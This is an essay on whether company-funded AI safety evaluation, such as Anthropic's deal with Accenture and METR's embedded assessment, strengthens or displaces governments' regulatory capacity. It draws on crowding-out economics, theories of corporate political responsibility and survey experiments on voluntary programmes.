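# Company-Funded Safety Work and the State's Capacity to Regulate

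## Regulatory capacity, and how private money can add to it or displace it

Companies pay for much of the work that keeps their products safe, and some of it resembles a government regulator's work, such as testing products, inspecting factories and recording faults. Drug makers, aircraft manufacturers and clothing brands have done this for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do it too, while few governments have built much testing ability of their own. This spending may make a government better able to oversee the companies that pay, but it may also give the government less reason to learn how to do so.

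In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, engaged the consulting firm Accenture to carry out evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. According to the company's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there are no standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money and is paying directly because neither exists yet. Accenture is also a large customer of Anthropic, and no other organisation has a larger deployment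 of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

A company is buying testing for itself that, by its own account, a government or a common fund should buy. This spending adds to the state's capacity if it trains testers whom governments can later hire or supervise, but the state may never build its own testing capacity if legislators conclude that someone else is already handling the work.

### The five parts of regulatory capacity

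State regulatory capacity is a government's practical ability to make, monitor and enforce rules. A regulator needs legal powers, such as the power to demand documents or stop a sale, as well as money, expert staff who can judge what a company tells them, and access to information that companies hold. It also needs independence from those companies, or it will not use its powers and resources against their wishes. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for scoring countries' AI policies, covers similar requirements. One of its more demanding indicators calls for ring-fenced, long-term funding and a plan to recruit, train and keep specialists.

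One part of regulatory capacity can grow while another stays the same or shrinks. A company that lends engineers to a ministry adds to the ministry's expertise but may reduce its independence. Information is probably the hardest part for a regulator to get from anyone other than the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, cites the observation that knowledge of an industry is scattered among its firms and becomes outdated as the industry changes. Firms will often share what they know, but the article also cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's warning that their expertise is entangled with their self-interest.

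### Why companies pay for a public good

Economists call a good "public" when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can stop others from using it. A published method for catching deceptive behaviour in AI models is an example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains that markets supply too little of such goods because the company that pays for safety bears the whole cost while its rivals share the benefit, so each company has a reason to wait for the others.

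Companies still pay for some safety work because they keep part of the benefit. They avoid losing customers over a model that misbehaves, and a reputation for safety can attract more. A firm may even want a stronger regulator. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a study in which firms race because their rivals are racing and because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Such a firm can gain from rules that bind everyone, since they let it slow down without falling behind its rivals.

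Private funders' motives also affect which research they pay for. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities. It found that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on problems that arise before a model's release, but a regulator also has to know what happens after release, for example in hospitals and banks.

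Not all safety research becomes a public good. A company can keep others from using a result until it publishes it, and a regulator cannot build on work it has not seen. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists reasons for withholding results, including that some safety findings would let competitors improve their models for free. That reason is sometimes sincere, and Blomquist and colleagues treat the overlap between safety and capability as a real obstacle to sharing.

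### The forms that support takes

Private support reaches safety work by several routes, and they differ mainly in who controls the money and who controls the results.

| Form | Who controls the money | Who controls the results |
|---|---|---|
| Grant: cash for a research project or body | The company sets the sum and often the topic, unless an independent panel makes the awards | The researcher, within the terms of the grant |
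| In-kind support: computing, model credits, access or staff time | The company, which can usually withdraw it at will | The recipient, within the company's confidentiality terms |
| User fee: a charge, set under law, that a regulated company pays to its regulator | The legislature sets the terms; the regulator spends the money | The regulator |
| Delegation: a regulator transfers checking work to private people or bodies who act on its behalf | Often the company, which may employ the people who check | The delegate makes the finding; the regulator can review or overrule it |
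| Company-hired auditor | The company, as client | The contract decides: the auditor writes, and the company may hold rights to cut |
| Training for officials | The company or its trade association | The company chooses the syllabus; officials make their own later decisions |

Control over an evaluator's results can matter more than control over its funding. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raises its own money and reported about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, and used it on the team's report about how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D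 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which of them rested on redacted evidence. That is more than many auditors' clients allow, but an outside regulator would have to take much of the report on trust.

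Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. A firm of Accenture's size may well meet this standard. Still, investors welcomed the September deal, sending Accenture's shares up 7% in extended trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026).

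One answer is to let companies hire auditors and have the state oversee the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that most governments cannot recruit and keep enough specialists to inspect the most advanced models themselves. It proposes that governments set minimum standards of independence and competence, accredit the auditing firms and punish negligent or misleading audits. The state would have much less testing to do, but it would still need expertise, because officials have to recognize a bad audit before they can punish it.

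### Crowding out and crowding in

Private provision crowds out the state's own effort when it leads the state to do less of the same thing, and crowds it in when it increases the state's own effort or ability. Most economists who study the subject ask whether government grants discourage private gifts. Heutel (2009), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, also asked how private gifts affect government grants.

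In his basic model, person *i* has income *y*ᵢ, pays tax *τ*ᵢ and gives *g*ᵢ to a public good, which leaves *c*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ − *τ*ᵢ to spend. The amount of the public good, *G*, is the sum of everyone's gifts and taxes. People care only about *c*ᵢ and *G*, and both depend on the gift and the tax only through their sum, *g*ᵢ + *τ*ᵢ. If one person gives one unit more, a government that wants the best outcome for its citizens can cut that person's tax by one unit (d*τ*ᵢ/d*g*ᵢ = −1). This restores the position it had already judged best, so the extra gift adds nothing to *G*.

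The result depends on the strong assumptions that the government is benevolent, that givers get no satisfaction from the act of giving, and that private money does exactly what public money does. The last assumption fits regulation badly. A private laboratory can replace a state laboratory, but private spending cannot replace the legal power to take a product off the market. One would therefore expect private money to displace the state's testing and expertise but leave its legal powers in place, with fewer people able to use them.

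In a hypothetical case of partial crowding out, a state spends 10 a year on safety work. Companies then spend 6 on similar work outside the state, and the state responds by cutting 4. Total spending rises from 10 to 12, so the public may well be safer this year, but the state's own effort falls from 10 to 6. The crowding-out rate is the state's cut divided by the private money, 4/6, or about 67 cents on the dollar.

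Actual estimates of this rate vary widely and give very different results when applied to the invented state. In tax returns from almost 30,000 American charities over six years, Heutel found signs that private gifts reduced government grants, but the effect was not statistically significant. *Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education* (Sav, 2012) studied more than 1,000 public colleges and universities in the United States and estimated that they lost 83 cents of state funding per donated dollar, with a loss of $1.10 at two-year colleges. In health, *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2013) discusses an estimate that each dollar of foreign aid lowered governments' own health spending by at least 43 cents.

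| Crowding-out rate | Origin of the rate | State's own spending | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No response by the state | 10 | 16 |
| 0.43 | Health aid, the estimate that Batniji and Bendavid discuss | 7.4 | 13.4 |
| 0.67 | The invented example | 6 | 12 |
| 0.83 | US public colleges and universities, Sav | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| 1 | Basic model, Heutel | 4 | 10 |
| 1.10 | US two-year colleges, Sav | 3.4 | 9.4 |

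If the state cuts its own safety spending by only part of what a company contributes (a crowd-out rate between 0 and 1), total spending rises above the original 10 while the state's own spending falls. The company can then truthfully report that safety work has grown, even though the state has become less able to do it. None of these rates comes from a regulator, so they show what is possible and do not predict what will happen to AI oversight.

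If the companies instead pay their 6 into the regulator's own budget, and the state makes the same cut of 4, total spending is again 12, but the regulator has all of it. It can hire more people than before, and they work for the public. It also depends on industry for half its income. If the payments are voluntary and the companies stop, the regulator's budget drops to 6, well below the 10 it started with. A fee fixed in law prevents the companies from simply stopping, though they can still lobby over its terms.

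Paying the state directly does not prevent it from cutting its own spending. *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, a study of low- and middle-income countries, found that aid passing through the government's budget displaced the government's own health spending. Rules can help prevent such cuts. *Does Government Funding Change Behavior?*, a review of research on grants, concludes that institutional constraints account for some of the cases in which local governments do not cut their own spending.

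Some donors make their funding conditional on the government adding money of its own. *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal* quotes a donor who requires the government to add at least 25% of what the donor provides. The government's contribution counts as crowding in only if it is new money, since a ministry can also meet the condition by relabelling what it already spends or by cutting elsewhere. Several people interviewed in Senegal said that outside funding had lowered government health spending, though some officials denied it.

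Private money can also crowd in public money without any condition attached. In a second version of Heutel's model, one funder's money signals quality and so attracts the other's. His data strongly support this effect for government grants attracting private gifts. A company-funded test that works could, in principle, similarly persuade a finance ministry to pay for a laboratory.

### Pre-emption and capture

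Voluntary work by companies can also reduce the demand for binding law, an effect called pre-emption here. (American lawyers use the same word for federal law that overrides state law.) *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models pre-emption as deterrence. Campaigning for regulation takes consumers time and money, so firms can prevent a campaign by restraining themselves just enough that it is no longer worthwhile. The paper's American data are consistent with this idea, as firms cut toxic releases when growing membership of conservation groups made regulation more likely. The working-paper version sets out conditions under which self-regulation makes some people better off and nobody worse off. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* provides experimental support for the political part of the argument, finding that modest company programmes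 dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter rules.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only when a policy outcome is against the public interest and industry influence produced it. By that definition, the regulator in the example, which gets half its income from industry, is exposed to capture but not yet captured. The paper also maintains that some industry participation is desirable because it brings regulators knowledge they lack.

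In interviews conducted in early 2024, most of 17 AI policy experts did not think regulatory capture had already happened in American AI policy, and most worried about rules that were too weak or missing. In ten of the interviews, experts identified influence over academics as a channel for capture, and in nine they identified the management of information. Companies can use research grants and privileged access for either purpose.

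### Weak states and thin regulators

The same payment has different effects in different countries. A thin regulator is an under-resourced agency in an otherwise strong state. The United States has courts that enforce judgments and a working tax system, yet *Law Proofing the Future* quotes a finding of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise", with pay too low to recruit and keep specialists. At the state level, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records public comments that doubted California's technical expertise, including a few that were pessimistic about whether meaningful oversight was possible. More money and better salaries would do much to fix a thin regulator, but private help could make legislators feel less need to provide them.

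A weak state cannot reliably make and enforce rules across its territory or economy, and the regulator's budget may be the smaller problem. An inspector with a new laboratory achieves little if court cases take ten years or the factory owner sits in the cabinet. Private provision may save lives in such a state, and at first it may displace almost nothing because the state provided so little. But it can become the only system, with records and trained staff that belong to someone other than the state. This creates a problem for the division-of-labour argument, which has companies do the safety work they are best placed to do while the state sets and enforces the rules.

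### The counterfactual test

Whether company money adds to a regulator's capacity or displaces it depends on what the state would have been able to do without the money. Comparing budgets before and after can't show this, because a budget may fall in an unrelated recession, or grow but by less than it otherwise would have. Companies may also step in because the state has already withdrawn. Heutel used statistical methods to separate the two directions of causation for charities, but even with his large data set, his result for private gifts was uncertain. In the dispute over health aid, Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, defended the finding of displacement but still called for better data to measure its size. There are far fewer regulators than charities, so the evidence on regulators has to come mostly from case histories.

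Public alarm also makes it harder to estimate what would have happened without private funding. The forum post *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that visible warning signs push companies, governments and the public to spend more on safety, so funding that removes those signs may replace effort that would have come anyway. The argument doesn't apply to work that leaves the signs in place, such as research on verifying treaties. The post offers a model without measurements, but it identifies a loss that budgets don't record, that of the law or agency that a small, visible failure would have produced.

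By this test, the Accenture deal has probably displaced little so far, since nothing suggests that any government was about to place its own testers inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Its effect over the full five years is harder to judge. Britain and the United States already have small public bodies that test AI models, and either government could enlarge them, or could leave them small because of the $2 billion of private evaluation.

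## The division-of-labour argument and the problem of weak states

The division-of-labour argument has a moral version, about duties, which explains why a company may pursue its business and leave justice to public institutions. It also has a functional version, about who is good at what, which explains why a company should pay for safety research. Both versions assume a state that can make and enforce rules.

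### The moral version

The American philosopher John Rawls held that justice is mainly a property of a society's "basic structure", meaning its major political and economic institutions and the way they work together. Mäkinen and Kourula (2012), in *Pluralism in Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, apply his view to companies. The argument has four premises:

1. Honest transactions can add up to an unjust society. Rawls argued that, without political control, wealth and power become concentrated over time, even if nobody cheats.
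2. No single person or company can correct this. One employer's generosity hardly changes how a whole country distributes income, and a duty to keep trying would take over everything else in life.
3. Public institutions can correct it through taxes, schools, courts and regulation, and they answer to citizens for how they do so.
4. Those institutions exist and do their job.

Companies may therefore pursue their own ends within the rules, "secure in the knowledge", as Rawls put it, that the necessary corrections are happening elsewhere. Later philosophers called this a division of moral labour. Thomas Nagel used it to explain how people can accept that everyone's claims count equally and still lead lives of their own. Samuel Scheffler stressed that Rawls's principles apply to major institutions and do not tell individuals or associations how to act in general.

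Companies keep some responsibility for justice under the division-of-labour argument, because Rawls also gave everyone a duty to support just institutions. For a company, that duty would plausibly include paying its taxes and not lobbying to leave its regulator underfunded.

### The functional version

Political scientists have long argued that governments make better rules when they draw on the knowledge of the people they regulate. Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, reviews this literature, which is about public policy in general. Applied to safety research, the argument runs:

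1. Companies have knowledge and money that the state lacks. An AI developer knows how it trained a model and can test it before anyone outside has seen it.
2. Only the state can bind every company, including one that refuses to cooperate.
3. Neither side can easily acquire what the other has. A ministry struggles to hire enough specialists, and a company has no lawful way to force its rivals to run a test.
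4. The state turns what companies learn into rules and enforces them.

Companies should therefore do or fund the research, and the state should set and enforce the rules.

The two versions differ on what companies should do. A company that obeys the law but funds no safety research does nothing wrong on the moral version, while on the functional version it wastes knowledge that nobody else has. The functional version also brings companies close to rule-making, because they help identify problems and suggest solutions. Börzel warns that companies may use such a position to weaken or block rules whose cost they will bear. Anyone who holds both versions has to distinguish useful advice from rule-making.

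### When the state cannot do its half

On the moral version of the argument, companies lose their permission to leave justice to others if the state cannot make or enforce the rules, because nobody else is then taking care of it. In a country with no law on chemical waste, a factory can obey every law and still poison a river. The argument includes no account of what the factory's owner should do instead.

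On the functional version of the division-of-labour argument, safety research loses much of its use when the state is weak. A developer can publish a good test for dangerous behaviour in AI models, but no authority can require other developers to run it. Börzel adds that a weak government cannot take a task back from a company that performs it badly, because it handed the task over for lack of means. Such a government may also lack the expertise to judge whether a policy that companies recommend is in the public interest.

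States with limited capacity are common. Krasner and Risse (2014), in *External Actors, State-Building, and Service Provision in Areas of Limited Statehood*, note that almost every state has full legal sovereignty, but states differ widely in their ability to make and carry out policy. They also reject the idea that weak states are anarchic, because other bodies provide services there. According to Risse and Stollenwerk (2018), statehood is a matter of degree, and a state may be weak in only one policy area. They count only a small percentage of the world's states as fully effective. A country may therefore collect taxes well but have nobody who can evaluate an AI model. Its AI regulator would be weak, and the premise of a capable state would fail for AI while holding in most other policy areas.

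For the division-of-labour argument to hold, the state must be willing as well as able to do its part. Kourula and Mäkinen, writing about business and human rights, object to blaming abuses on weak states. They cite the legal scholar Michael Santoro, who observed that governments commit the worst violations against their own people, and that the victims would hardly call those governments weak. A government that can imprison union leaders has the power to inspect factories, but it may not be willing to.

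### Companies that take on governing tasks

One answer is that companies should fill the gap themselves. The business scholars Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo developed this view in the 2000s under the name "political corporate social responsibility". *Managing for Political Corporate Social Responsibility* (Scherer, Rasche and colleagues, 2016) says companies become political actors when they join public deliberation and collective decisions, and when they provide public goods or limit public harms where the authorities cannot or will not do so. Examples include health care, education and labour standards among suppliers.

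Scherer and Palazzo were responding to the growth of multinational companies after the Cold War. No binding international law governed these companies, and by moving production, or threatening to, they could push governments into competing to lower their standards. Many also worked in conflict zones or under repressive governments. Campaigners attacked them over child labour and pollution, and from the early 1990s some companies wrote codes of conduct for suppliers, audited factories and invested in local health care. Scherer and Palazzo wanted such companies to earn their new role by debating openly with the people affected and accepting democratic control over how they were run.

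Mäkinen and Kourula reply that debate is not enough without public institutions behind it. If a company supplies people's basic rights, their citizenship starts to resemble a private contract, with terms that depend on bargaining power. For example, if a mining company runs the only clinic in a district and invites residents to discuss its dust emissions, they are free to complain, but they know the company could close the clinic. Mäkinen and Kourula think this arrangement fits a libertarian society, in which private agreements replace most public institutions, although they accept that Scherer and Palazzo are not libertarians. They also note that Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher on whom Scherer and Palazzo rely, left final decisions to formal political institutions.

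Scherer and colleagues answer that they never claimed voluntary rules were better than law. They want to know what would make private rules legitimate where government is absent, corrupt or repressive and there may be no other rules. They also concede that earlier work in their field was too sceptical about government regulation.

I would be unfair to treat this as an evasion, but the clinic problem remains.

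Nobody can make the company keep consulting the residents once acting on their answers becomes expensive. Companies can bind themselves by contract, as clothing brands did over factory safety in the Bangladesh Accord, but someone must be able to enforce the contract. The record of voluntary schemes is also discouraging. Scherer and colleagues cite research finding that heavy spending on factory audits did not significantly reduce excessive overtime, safety risks or even child labour. This is a serious problem for a position whose main appeal is that companies can help where the state does not.

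### A duty to help build institutions

The business ethicist Nien-hê Hsieh argues in *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?* (2009) that multinationals should promote well-ordered social and political institutions in host countries that lack them. Hsieh starts from *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls's book on justice between societies, and derives the responsibility from the ordinary duty not to cause harm.

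Avoiding harm is a long way from building institutions, but one way to connect them is to compare two identical factories. In a country with working courts and inspectors, someone will probably notice a toxic leak, stop it and make the owner compensate the victims. In a country without them, the same leak may go on for years. To avoid doing harm there, a company must either help create the bodies that would catch its mistakes or stay away.

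Florian Wettstein, another business ethicist, accepts the duty but not this basis for it. In *For Better or for Worse* (2010) he argues that a duty to promote just institutions must rest on a positive obligation to do good. A duty not to harm does seem to end once a company has cleaned up its own operations, which is much less work than building a court system. Wettstein looks for the positive obligation in companies' "private political authority", a notion he takes from Stephen Kobrin, on the grounds that those who hold political power also have political responsibilities. The two foundations could give different results for an AI developer that sells access to its models from abroad. If its products do little harm in a country but schools and ministries there have come to depend on them, the developer would owe the country little under Hsieh's argument but could owe it a lot under Wettstein's.

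Hsieh also considers the objection that foreign companies have no business shaping another country's institutions. This objection is particularly awkward in safety regulation, because the company would be helping to build the body that polices it. A defender could answer that a company can pay into a fund that the host government or an international body controls, or support general institutions such as courts, without choosing the inspectors or writing their rules. But a new regulator most needs specialised knowledge from an AI developer, and knowledge is harder to pool than money. The risk of capture is therefore greatest when the company supplies that knowledge, which is also the help that is hardest to replace.

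The duty Hsieh proposes at least rightly requires companies to work on the host country's institutions. A company therefore does not fulfil it by running an excellent private clinic or testing laboratory that disappears when the company leaves.

### A limited role for companies and a rebuilt state

Other writers want to keep companies out of government and restore public authority instead. Mäkinen and Kasanen (2016), in *Boundaries Between Business and Politics*, call for more attention to binding international rules and to the boundary between business and politics. As Scherer and colleagues describe their argument, companies that help to regulate will abuse that position to promote their own interests. Another reason for the boundary is accountability, since citizens can punish a government at the polls or in court when it neglects the public interest, while a company has no public mandate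 to answer for.

The demand that companies keep to business is much older than this debate, and its supporters have held opposite views of the state. Mäkinen and Kourula recall that Theodore Levitt warned in 1958 against the social responsibility of business because he wanted a strong democratic state to look after the general welfare. The economist Milton Friedman wanted the same restraint from companies but a small state. In a weak state, Levitt's advice makes sense only if someone also rebuilds the state, because otherwise people get neither private nor public protection.

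Building a competent inspectorate may take decades, but workers need safe factories now. The host government is not the only one with power over a multinational, which partly answers this objection. Kourula and Mäkinen draw on Judith Schrempf-Stirling, who argues that states still have significant legal means to regulate their own companies' operations abroad, despite globalisation. Scherer and colleagues give the examples of British and American laws that punish companies for paying bribes abroad, and the American Dodd-Frank Act, which made listed companies investigate and report on minerals from conflict zones.

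These laws show that some governance gaps exist because rich countries choose to leave them open. But the laws can make a company behave better while leaving the host state as weak as before. A home government can reach only the companies under its jurisdiction, cannot send inspectors into a foreign factory without permission, and tends to pursue the abuses that its own voters care about.

### Why voluntary action depends on the threat of law

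Running clinics and building institutions both cost money, and a company can refuse to pay. The political scientists Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse asked why companies would agree. *Governance without a state* (2010) starts from the "shadow of hierarchy", a credible threat that the government will impose a rule if companies do not act on their own.

The threat changes a company's costs. Let *v* be the cost of a voluntary programme, *L* the cost of complying with a law, and *p* the chance that the government passes and enforces that law if companies do nothing. If the programme would prevent the law, a company that cares only about cost will volunteer when

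*v* < *p* × *L*.

Take an invented case in which the programme costs $2 million and the law would cost $10 million. With a 50% chance of an enforced law, doing nothing has an expected cost of $5 million, so the company volunteers. In a weak state the chance may be 10%. The expected cost is then $1 million, and the same company keeps its money. (The economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad have modelled a fuller version, with activists as well as a regulator.)

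The threat of government intervention also helps after companies have made their promises. Each company would like to quietly stop contributing while its rivals bear the cost, and Börzel notes that business associations can rarely punish members who do this. A government that can step in makes cheating less attractive.

Governments have the opposite incentive. A government that can easily impose its will has little reason to share decisions with companies, while a very weak one fears that richer and better-informed partners will capture it. Börzel concludes that voluntary governance needs a moderate threat of state-imposed rules. This creates a puzzle, because the weaker the state, the more its people need voluntary action by companies and the less likely they are to get it. In stronger states, this threat encourages companies to act before the state does.

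Yet some companies provide public goods in weak states. *Governance Without Government*, a working-paper version of Börzel and Risse's article, criticises Western research for taking the modern state as its model and so overlooking substitutes for the threat of law. Börzel describes four such substitutes.

| Substitute | Why a company acts | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of going without | It needs a public good that nobody else will provide | Multinationals in South Africa invested heavily in the fight against HIV/AIDS | It may help only its employees and their families |
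| Foreign or international law | A government elsewhere can punish it | British and American bribery laws | The law reaches only some companies |
| The market | Campaigns can drive away its customers | Companies with well-known brands impose standards on their suppliers | Companies without a brand to protect have little to fear |
| The community | Neighbours or other companies in the industry can make bad conduct costly | People in the Niger Delta joined international campaigners against Shell | Pressure works best when foreign states or international bodies take it up |

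Communities sometimes put pressure on nearby companies. In *Racing to the Top?*, Börzel, Thauer and Hönke describe Sans Fibre, a textile company in Cape Town that heavily polluted the surrounding neighbourhoods under apartheid. After South Africa's transition to democracy, residents ran a media campaign and protested at the factory gates. The timing suggests that even community pressure depends partly on the state, which must at least let people protest.

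In *How Much Statehood Does It Take*, Börzel (2012) qualifies her earlier list of substitutes. She finds that they still depend on a strong state, though a foreign one can be enough. Consumer campaigns, for example, work mainly on companies that sell in well-governed countries. She also distinguishes limiting harm from supplying public goods. Companies increasingly accept that they should pollute less, but running an HIV clinic costs far more, and only the fear of going without such goods seems to have made companies invest heavily in them.

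Companies may have less reason to make up for a weak state when the problem is AI safety. A car maker in South Africa loses trained workers to HIV/AIDS, so it has a business reason to pay for treatment. A developer that sells a model over the internet may have no workforce in the country and no site there where people can protest, so it has little to lose if the local AI regulator cannot do its job. Pressure is more likely to come from foreign law and damage to the developer's reputation, which both depend on people in other countries paying attention.

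Börzel and Risse have since become more optimistic about weak states. In *Governance Under Anarchy* (2021), they attribute good governance there to fair and transparent institutions, governors whom people accept, and trust among citizens. Hönke and Thauer (2014), in *Multinational Corporations and Service Provision in Sub-Saharan Africa*, similarly argue that companies' services must be legitimate to be effective, and that the design of the programme matters. If they are right, the premise that the state must be capable is too strict for some local services. That premise is harder to relax for AI safety, because trust among neighbours gives them no power over a developer on another continent.

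### What each position predicts

These positions disagree about what ought to happen, but each also implies something about what will happen when companies pay for safety.

| Position | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and states divide the labour | Company-funded research leads to enforced rules in strong states and seldom in weak ones | Weak states turn the research into enforced rules about as often as strong states |
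| Companies take on governing tasks | Company schemes reduce harm where the state is absent, especially if the people affected share control | Harm continues after years of audits and consultation |
| Companies help to build institutions | The state keeps more staff, money and powers after the company leaves, and uses them against the company when necessary | The institution shrinks when the money stops, or never acts against its donor |
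| Companies keep to a limited role | Private provision reduces the state's effort and the public's demands on it | The state does more after companies step in |
| Voluntary action needs a threat (Börzel and Risse) | In weak states, action comes mostly from companies that face one of the substitutes | Companies under no such pressure do just as much |

*The Impact of Multinational Enterprises on Public Governance Institutions* describes places where the state does not provide basic services and local people have come to expect them from multinationals, which often comply reluctantly. This fits the prediction that private provision takes public pressure off the state, but it could also be a stage on the way to a public service. Distinguishing these explanations would require following the same places for years to see whether, when a clinic is empty, residents keep complaining to the company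 or start complaining to the ministry.

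## Experiments on voluntary company action and support for regulation

A voluntary programme can pre-empt a law only if it changes what voters, campaigners or officials want. Researchers have tested this by describing a company programme to people and asking whether they support a law on the same problem. Most of these experiments concern the environment, and their results differ on whether voluntary action lowers support for a law, raises it or has no effect.

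### When a whole industry takes part

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Stanford researchers Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz asked Americans about six possible environmental laws. A baseline question on each law gave an argument for it and one against. Other versions described a voluntary programme by companies and then asked about the same law. The programme was either modest or ambitious, and either all or half of the companies in the industry took part.

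| Issue | Strict law | Modest programme | Ambitious programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban on sales | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
| Fuel efficiency | At least 60 miles per gallon for new cars by 2020 | At least 40 miles per gallon | At least 50 |
| Genetically modified food | Ban | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Neonics, insecticides that may harm bees | Ban | Free safety training for farmers | Training, and no sales to growers of crops that attract bees |
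| Plastic food and drink packaging | Ban | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Wind turbines | Ban where birds may be at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer bird deaths |

Some of the modest programmes required very little of companies. American law already required neonic pesticide labels to explain how to avoid harming bees, so free training added little to this requirement. The tuna programme was a bigger step, since only 2–3% of the world's oceans were protected from tuna fishing at the time.

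The researchers surveyed voters, environmental activists and government officials. To recruit some of the activists, the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, emailed a random sample of its members, donors and subscribers to political alerts. In late 2013, 2,374 of them completed the survey. Other activists had signed an online petition on climate change. The researchers emailed 10,710 signatories, and 1,722 (16%) clicked through. The officials came from two separate samples.

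Relatively modest programmes reduced support for the strict law in all three groups, most strongly when every company joined. The 2017 working paper made the stronger claim that the effect occurred "only when nearly all companies" joined. The questions described either half or all of an industry joining, so the results can't show at what point between the two the effect begins.

A framework from Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, helps to explain why participation matters. It writes public demand for more regulation as

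*R* = *R*(*P*(*L*), *M*(*L*)).

*L* is how much people think companies are already doing. *P* is how much good they expect from further government policy, which falls as *L* rises. *M* is the cost of asking companies for still more, which rises with *L*. Demand for regulation increases with *P* and decreases with *M*, so a convincing voluntary programme reduces demand by lowering *P* and raising *M*.

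When only half the industry joins, simple arithmetic makes *L* lower. If half the wind companies cut bird deaths by 25% and the other half make no change, total deaths fall by about 12.5%. The law also still has an obvious use, because unlike a voluntary programme it can bind the companies that stayed out. Once everyone has joined, a supporter of the law has to argue that the promises are too weak, which is harder to explain than the fact that some companies made none.

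This gives an industry a reason to prefer a broad, shallow programme, because no member loses ground to a rival and all share the political protection. But the industry has to keep every company in the programme, since one large company leaving may bring back much of the demand for law.

Two features of the experiment probably make pre-emption look easier than it is. Participants had to assume the companies would keep their promises, and in the wind question they had to accept the fall in bird deaths as fact. Five of the six laws were also bans of some kind. Someone who stops supporting a ban on tuna sales may still want tighter catch limits, so the study measured demand for drastic laws and is weaker evidence about demand for ordinary regulation.

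### When a single company acts

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested whether company action lowers support for a law, because people think the problem is being handled, or raises it, because people notice a problem they had ignored and conclude that it needs regulating. The American Bar Foundation's description of the project, *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, uses the example of whether McDonald's customers would be more willing to support a law against cages after the company gave up eggs from caged hens.

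Across two studies, Dana and Nadler found that announced changes in company practice could increase support for legislation requiring the same practice, though the effect depended on people's politics. A later paper, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023), describes the increase as moderate and as larger among conservatives. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) Conservatives who distrust campaigners may take the same message more seriously from a large company.

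Two differences in design could explain why this result contradicts the Stanford one. The first is how many companies take part. When only one company makes a commitment, a law could still change the rest of the industry. The second is what the law requires. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the company was already doing, so the company's conduct showed that the law was workable. The laws in the Stanford study went far beyond the voluntary programmes, so the programmes could serve as a milder substitute.

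Kim and colleagues ran two further preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 participants, chosen to resemble the American population. The first tested whether Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste affected support for proposed laws that give people money back for returning bottles. Some participants read about the pledges, and some learned that Coca-Cola supported or opposed such a law. The pledges improved the company's moral reputation but had no statistically significant effect on support for the law, and they did not make Coca-Cola's position on it more persuasive.

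In the second experiment, the researchers tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonics, a little-known issue on which the Stanford study had found its largest effect, and added an endorsement of Walmart's efforts by the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Participants then gave their views on a full ban, a ban for lawns and gardens, and a labelling rule. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 in a comparison between different people, and by about 5 in a comparison of the same people's answers before and after.

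The small change seems to be the net result of two larger, opposing effects. People who read about Walmart's efforts tended to think the company was less likely to oppose regulation, and this belief was associated with more support for regulation. They also tended to think the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support for regulation. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

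Kim and colleagues also repeated the Stanford test of an industry-wide programme. Information about the programme had no detectable effect on support for regulation in the full sample. Among people who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, a marginally significant result. Excluding people who failed the check makes sense if they had not taken in the message, but those who remain may differ from the public in other ways.

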